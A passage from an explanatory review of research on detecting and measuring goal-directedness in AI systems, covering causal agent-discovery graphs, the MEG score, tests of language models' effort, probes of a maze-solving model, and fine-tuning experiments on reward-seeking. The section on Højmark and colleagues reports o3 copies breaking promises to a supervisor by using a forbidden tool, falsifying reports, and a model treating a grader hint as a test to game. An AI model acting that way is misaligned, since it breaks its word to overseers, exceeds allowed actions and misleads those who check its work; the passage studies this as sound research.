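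Kenton and colleagues acknowledge two cases in which Algorithm 2 fails, both of which violate their assumption that agents have separate, connected groups of decisions and utilities. In the first, an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can learn only by watching what the human does. The robot and human share one utility, so terminal edges connect all their decisions and Algorithm 2 identifies a single agent. In the second, an agent's action does not lead to its own utility. For example, a cook's dishes affect a diner's enjoyment, but the cook's income tonight depends only on whether the diner comes. The diner decides by reputation, so the cook's policy affects the cook's income through the diner's policy, although the dishes do not affect it directly. Algorithm 2 labels the cook's action and income as chance variables and so fails to identify the cook as an agent.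 In both cases, Kenton and colleagues believe that the mechanised graph is right and that the error arises when Algorithm 2 converts it into a game graph.

Two agents with a shared utility can sometimes be modelled as one, and Jørgensen and colleagues show that this depends on how the agents reason as well as what they want. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If each simply responds as well as possible to the other, they may settle on 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 and 1, so the one-agent model is not a valid abstraction. If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the one-agent model is valid.

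### A thermometer in three models

The labels can change with the choice of variables, even when everyone agrees about the facts. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer that a manufacturer builds from it, and whether its readings are correct. If the designer learned that people would measure temperature on a different scale, they would change the blueprint. Three modellers who each include different variables get different labels from the algorithms.

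| Variables included | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| Thermometer and correct reading | Left out | Decision | Utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | Decision | Utility | Left out |

The thermometer can be a chance variable, a decision or a goal, depending on what else the model contains. These answers are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism differs between models. When the model includes the blueprint, the mechanism is the rule for turning a blueprint into a thermometer, which does not depend on the temperature scale. If the blueprint is left out, the mechanism is the probability of each kind of thermometer, and this changes with the scale because it now includes the effect of the designer's choice.

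If a model omits an agent's real utility, the algorithms label the variables that directly feed into it as utilities. An investigator who forgot to include the real goal could mistake a means for an end, which is a serious error for predicting what a system will do when that means stops working. Similarly, if the model omits a decision, the algorithms label the variables it directly affects as decisions.

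All three models contain exactly one agent, which fits Kenton's expectation that simplifying a model rarely hides an agent. But a model simplified to only the thermometer contains no agent, because it has no second mechanism for the first to respond to.

Kenton and colleagues advise that a variable should represent something that matters, either as a means of influence or for its own sake, and that the modeller should know how to measure and set it. They add that one variable's value should never logically rule out a value of another. Jørgensen and colleagues find this last rule hard to keep when goals are variables. If one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, their utilities are linked by definition rather than by cause. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore treat a utility as a function of the other variables instead of giving it a place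 in the graph.

### What makes a variable a mechanism?

The most basic objection, made in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), is that *Discovering Agents* does not define what makes a variable a mechanism rather than an ordinary variable. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, moves towards it and gets it. One can draw this with three ordinary variables: the cheese's position, the mouse's movement, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. This graph has no mechanism variables, so the algorithm finds no agent.

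But the cheese's position also determines how movement turns into cheese, so a modeller can call the position a mechanism and the mouse's response to it a policy. The algorithm then finds an agent, even though the causal structure is essentially the same. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure that needs no mechanism labels, but it also depends heavily on which variables the modeller chooses.

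Ryan Carey, who co-wrote the 2021 work on incentives, raised a similar objection in the comments on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues. Carey wrote that applying the definition to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy and which of its causes represent the agent's influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition showed the difficulty of identifying agents more than a practical way to do it.

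Specialists have had trouble with the labels too. Kenton and colleagues note that Eric Langlois and Everitt, in an earlier paper about agents whose actions a human can override, drew a policy as if it were an ordinary variable. The diagram could suggest that, before acting, the agent sees whether the human has overridden it, but the agent only adapts its policy to how overriding works.

Everitt replied to Carey that repeated interaction supplies the division. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* shows how, using a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The derivation starts with two rounds:

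1. The policy in round two depends on the choice and the reward in round one.
2. The modeller removes the choice and reward of round one from the graph. The influence that passed through that reward becomes a direct arrow from the reward's mechanism in round one to the policy in round two.
3. The modeller merges each mechanism in round one with its counterpart in round two. Setting a merged mechanism means setting it in both rounds, and observing it means observing it in round two.

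The resulting mechanised graph has a terminal edge from the reward's mechanism to the policy, and Algorithm 2 correctly finds one decision and one utility. The modeller had to know only the ordinary variables and that the situation repeats.

This reply deals with much of the mouse example. If each round is one search for cheese, the cheese's position is an ordinary variable, because it changes from round to round. The mouse's policy is to go towards the cheese. To test for an agent, an experimenter must make a lasting change, such as rebuilding the box so that moving left takes the mouse to the right. A real mouse would learn to go the other way, but a clockwork mouse that always rolls towards cheese would not. The graph with three ordinary variables describes both mice equally well and lacks the information needed to tell them apart, so it is not a serious fault in the algorithm that its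 answer changes when that information is added.

The reply is weaker where nothing repeats, or where an agent changes its policy in the middle of a round, as a person may after hearing a single remark. The modeller must also choose how long a round is. A spinal reflex adapts if a round lasts many generations, but within one lifetime it is a fixed rule. Everitt counts the reflex as reflecting a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat reflects its designers' decisions, because evolution under other conditions would have given people other reflexes. He hoped to develop a notion of "proper agents", which adapt by themselves instead of inheriting their agency from the process that made them. Humans would qualify, but the ant probably would not quite.

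Everitt's other defence is that the work is valuable mainly because it clarifies concepts. Carey also agreed that the definition brings some conceptual clarity, so they disagree less than it first appears. The recommender and the actor-critic system support Everitt's point well. Imagining an experiment, without running one, was enough to show that the recommender's safety depends on how developers built the click model, and that the actor belongs in the diagram as an agent. But people had designed both systems and could list their parts. An investigator who faces an unfamiliar system would know what kind of change to look for, but would still have to decide which variables to measure and how long to wait for them to respond.

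## Can the test be applied to a trained neural network?

Investigators usually study a neural network after its training has ended. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, no longer change, so it cannot learn from what happens to it. This makes it difficult to apply a definition of agency based on adaptation.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the policy produced by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent under their test, although the training process is. They reason the same way about a thermostat. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

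The trained network acts in the world after its developers release it, and it can still pursue a harmful goal competently when its policy is frozen. Everitt's idea of "proper agents", which adapt by themselves, would separate a person from a thermostat. Language models are harder to classify because their weights are frozen but they respond to the text they are given.

### Retraining a network or informing it

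Suppose a network steers a mouse towards cheese, and an experimenter reverses the controls so that "left" moves the mouse right. She could train a new network with the reversed controls and see whether it learns to press the other button. If it does, the training process adapts to consequences. But the goal she finds this way may not be the original network's goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a game-playing system that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. If the developers had moved the coin around during training, the system would probably have learned to follow it. Retraining would therefore suggest that the goal was the coin, although the original network ignored it.

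The experimenter could instead tell the network about the controls without changing its weights. A language model can read this information in its prompt and press the other button, which is evidence that the network itself adapts. A network that sees only the grid cannot receive the information.

A sceptic could object that the language model followed one fixed rule from prompts to buttons. Whether this objection holds depends on how the investigator divides time into rounds, as with the spinal reflex. If a round is a single move and the message applies to the whole conversation, the model's rule for choosing moves has changed.

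Prompts can also fail in practice because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a capable model may not believe what it reads, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. In one of their examples, a model was told what its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, preferred. The model decided that this was a trap and deliberately chose the other side. Fine-tuning, a further round of training, can instil a belief without stating it in the conversation. But it changes the weights, so the experimenter has to assume that the new network differs from the old one only in that belief.

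Both methods are meant to change the model's beliefs about consequences without changing the consequences themselves. If its behaviour stays the same, the expected outcome may not influence its choices, or the model may not have believed or retained the new information.

### Scoring a policy that never changes

MacDermott and colleagues do without adaptation. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, scores how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does. The investigator picks a candidate utility function U. For every level of expected utility that a policy could reach, she finds the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible. These policies represent agents of every level of competence that pursue U and have no other tendencies. She then takes the one that best predicts the real system:

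MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and π′ ranges over the model policies. The sum covers all decisions D, Pa_D is the information available at D, and |dom(D)| is the number of options at D.

In a simple example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The model policies go towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. Setting β to log 2 gives 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, against log 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores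 0. The maximum rises with the number of decisions and options, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

A frozen policy can have a high MEG score. The clockwork mouse that always rolls towards cheese gets 0.69, the same as a real mouse that always goes there. Reversing the controls does not lower its score either, because MEG is as high for a system that always fails as for one that always succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that gives worse-than-random behaviour a negative score. With that variant, the clockwork mouse would drop from 0.69 to −0.69 after the reversal, while a real mouse would return to 0.69 once it had learned the new controls. Measuring this variant before and after an intervention could therefore do much of what the causal test does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest extending MEG to interventions in future work.

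MEG also fails to separate means from ends, which terminal edges are meant to do. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a target only through some intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. The mouse on the ice would therefore seem to care about its position at least as much as about the cheese. But this also lets an investigator find evidence of a long-term goal before the long-term outcome occurs.

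"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent must cross from one top corner to the other while wind pushes it towards a cliff. In the first experiment, the policy made some of its moves at random. The MEG score for the environment's own reward was 2.4 with 10% random moves and 0.20 with 50%.

In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to a region of length two, three and then four, and scored the best policy against the true reward each time. An easier goal should give a lower score, because more policies reach it by luck. The scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They describe the overall trend as a decrease, although the score rose at the last step. When they instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the policy, the score stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The best policy always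 headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like it was pursuing a narrower goal. For the one-square goal, the search averaged 34.3, although the true reward scored 37.8. The search can miss a better-fitting utility function in this way because it guarantees only a lower bound on the score.

The score drops surprisingly steeply, from 37.8 for a perfect policy to 2.4 for one with a few random moves. This is probably because MEG's model policies rarely make serious mistakes, whereas a random move beside a cliff is often a serious mistake. A system with a clear goal may therefore get a low score because it makes unusual errors.

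MacDermott and colleagues describe further limits. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. If the investigator leaves out the real target, the score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. The investigator must also be able to run other policies in the environment, and the calculation may take too much computation for large environments, although CliffWorld ran on a laptop.

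### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A system may do badly at a task because it lacks the skill or because it does not try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with a different score:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. To estimate the model's measuring skill, Everitt and colleagues gave it a separate task in which it only had to measure one block. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured that carefully every time. If random pairs averaged 15 cm, the simulation gave 18 cm, and the model built 17 cm, it would score two thirds.

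They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of their full ability. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of its full ability. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task.

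Much stronger models have since replaced these eight, so the results matter mainly as a demonstration of the method. The method measures only how hard a model pursues a goal the experimenter gives it. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and these goals would compete with careful measurement. A low score could therefore reflect another goal, but the test does not identify which one.

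### Looking inside the network

Behaviour is also ambiguous when a system may be mistaken about its surroundings. A robot that walks away from the exit may lack the goal of leaving, or may have a false belief about where the exit is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to tell such cases apart by examining the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through text versions of small mazes.

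Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to the model's performance. In another set of mazes, the model had to collect a key to open a door, and it always did. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. This comes close to a causal test of whether the key is a means or an end. The drop from 100% to 17% suggests that the model collected the key mostly to open the door, with some remaining tendency to pursue the key itself, which Arghal and colleagues tentatively attribute to the role of keys in games. But the model's input showed that the door was missing, so a fixed rule for reading mazes could produce the same drop.

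The researchers then trained probes, which are small networks that extract information from a larger network's internal activity. The better probe identified about 70% to 75% of the squares in a maze correctly and placed the goal near its true position. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map that the probe recovered. Among the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the errors.

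That conclusion needs some caution. The model's moves fitted the real maze better than the recovered map, which Arghal and colleagues attribute to having to pick a single goal square from a blurry map. Some agreement between the moves and the map would also arise by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open maze. More importantly, a probe can find information that the network does not use. The researchers replaced the network's internal activity with activity from a maze with a different goal or starting point. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing it in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had read the map, had no effect.

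Theory gives a reason to expect a capable system to contain some kind of model of its environment. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that an agent that performs nearly as well as possible under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Richens and other colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent that reliably achieves a wide range of goals requiring many steps must contain a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices.

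Neither kind of model is enough on its own to identify an agent's goal. A mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that avoids it need the same map. The agents in the 2025 theorem receive their goals as instructions, so an agent can use the same model of the world for every goal.

### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, come closer to the causal test. They ask whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. The two usually coincide during training, so ordinary behaviour cannot show which one the model is following.

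They therefore make two copies of a model and fine-tune each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards one thing and that the developer's leadership wants the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate. Including the leadership's preferences matters because a model that learned only about the grader might assume everyone else wanted the same thing.

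They first tried this on versions of another open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

They then studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, using copies saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the job only by using that tool.

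| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the late copy mostly went against what it had learned the leadership wanted. Its 87% rate was close to its rate before fine-tuning, so nearly all of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. That would make sense if the model already assumed that graders reward finished work. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. The late copy also followed the grader more on harmless coding style questions, while its choices in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little during training.

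Højmark and colleagues' work can be read as a search for an arrow from one mechanism, the grader's rule for giving rewards, to another, the model's policy, though they do not connect it to *Discovering Agents*. The policy changes when the model's belief about the rule changes, just as Mr Jones would water differently if he heard about the new grass. On this reading, the late copy of o3 adapts to the consequences of its actions, even though nobody retrained it on the task with a different reward.

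The comparison is limited because the experiment changes the model's beliefs about the grader but not the grader itself. It also does not show whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both. Their evidence that it increases during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. They had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Flaws in the documents are less likely to explain the difference between the early and late copies, since both learned from the same documents.

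### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such test can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a system fits the investigator's model of it, not a property of the system itself.

In one of their technical examples, a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, so random movement is as good a strategy as any for reaching the hole. They suggest that whether the mouse then counts as goal-directed depends on how one sets up the model. But MEG gives a clear answer of zero, because every policy has the same expected utility and so the only model policy is random guessing.

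Their objection about the content of goals is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and an investigator can always describe the goal more finely. She could separate some of these descriptions by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse first. But she can never test every description, and she will find only goals that she can express with her chosen variables. The thermometer that was a decision in one model and a utility in another shows that *Discovering Agents* has the same limitation.

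Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can read goals from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for such a classifier to recognise it. This is weak evidence about agents, since the networks only classified data points and did not act on an environment. Researchers could also have told the two groups apart by running the networks on data and observing their outputs, which is a reason to prefer behavioural experiments to inspecting weights.

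Rajcic and Søgaard also note that the calculations soon become intractable when agents interact. When two mice compete for cheese, for example, each one's best move depends on the other's. *Discovering Agents* can represent this situation, but that does not make the experiments practical to run. This difficulty counts against using the measures on large groups of AI systems, but it does not show that the systems have no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure something does not prove it is absent. They propose studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents, without first specifying the goals.

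A result can depend on an investigator's choices and still be objective once those choices are fixed. Speed depends on a frame of reference, but two people using the same frame will measure the same speed. Likewise, two laboratories that gave the late copy of o3 the same documents and the same task should find similar rates of promise-breaking, whatever they think about machine intentions. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as relative in this sense, as the evidence provided by a chosen set of variables. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use them only in suitable settings. A developer deciding whether to rely on a model's promises can use the 78-point difference without settling whether the model really wants its grader's approval.
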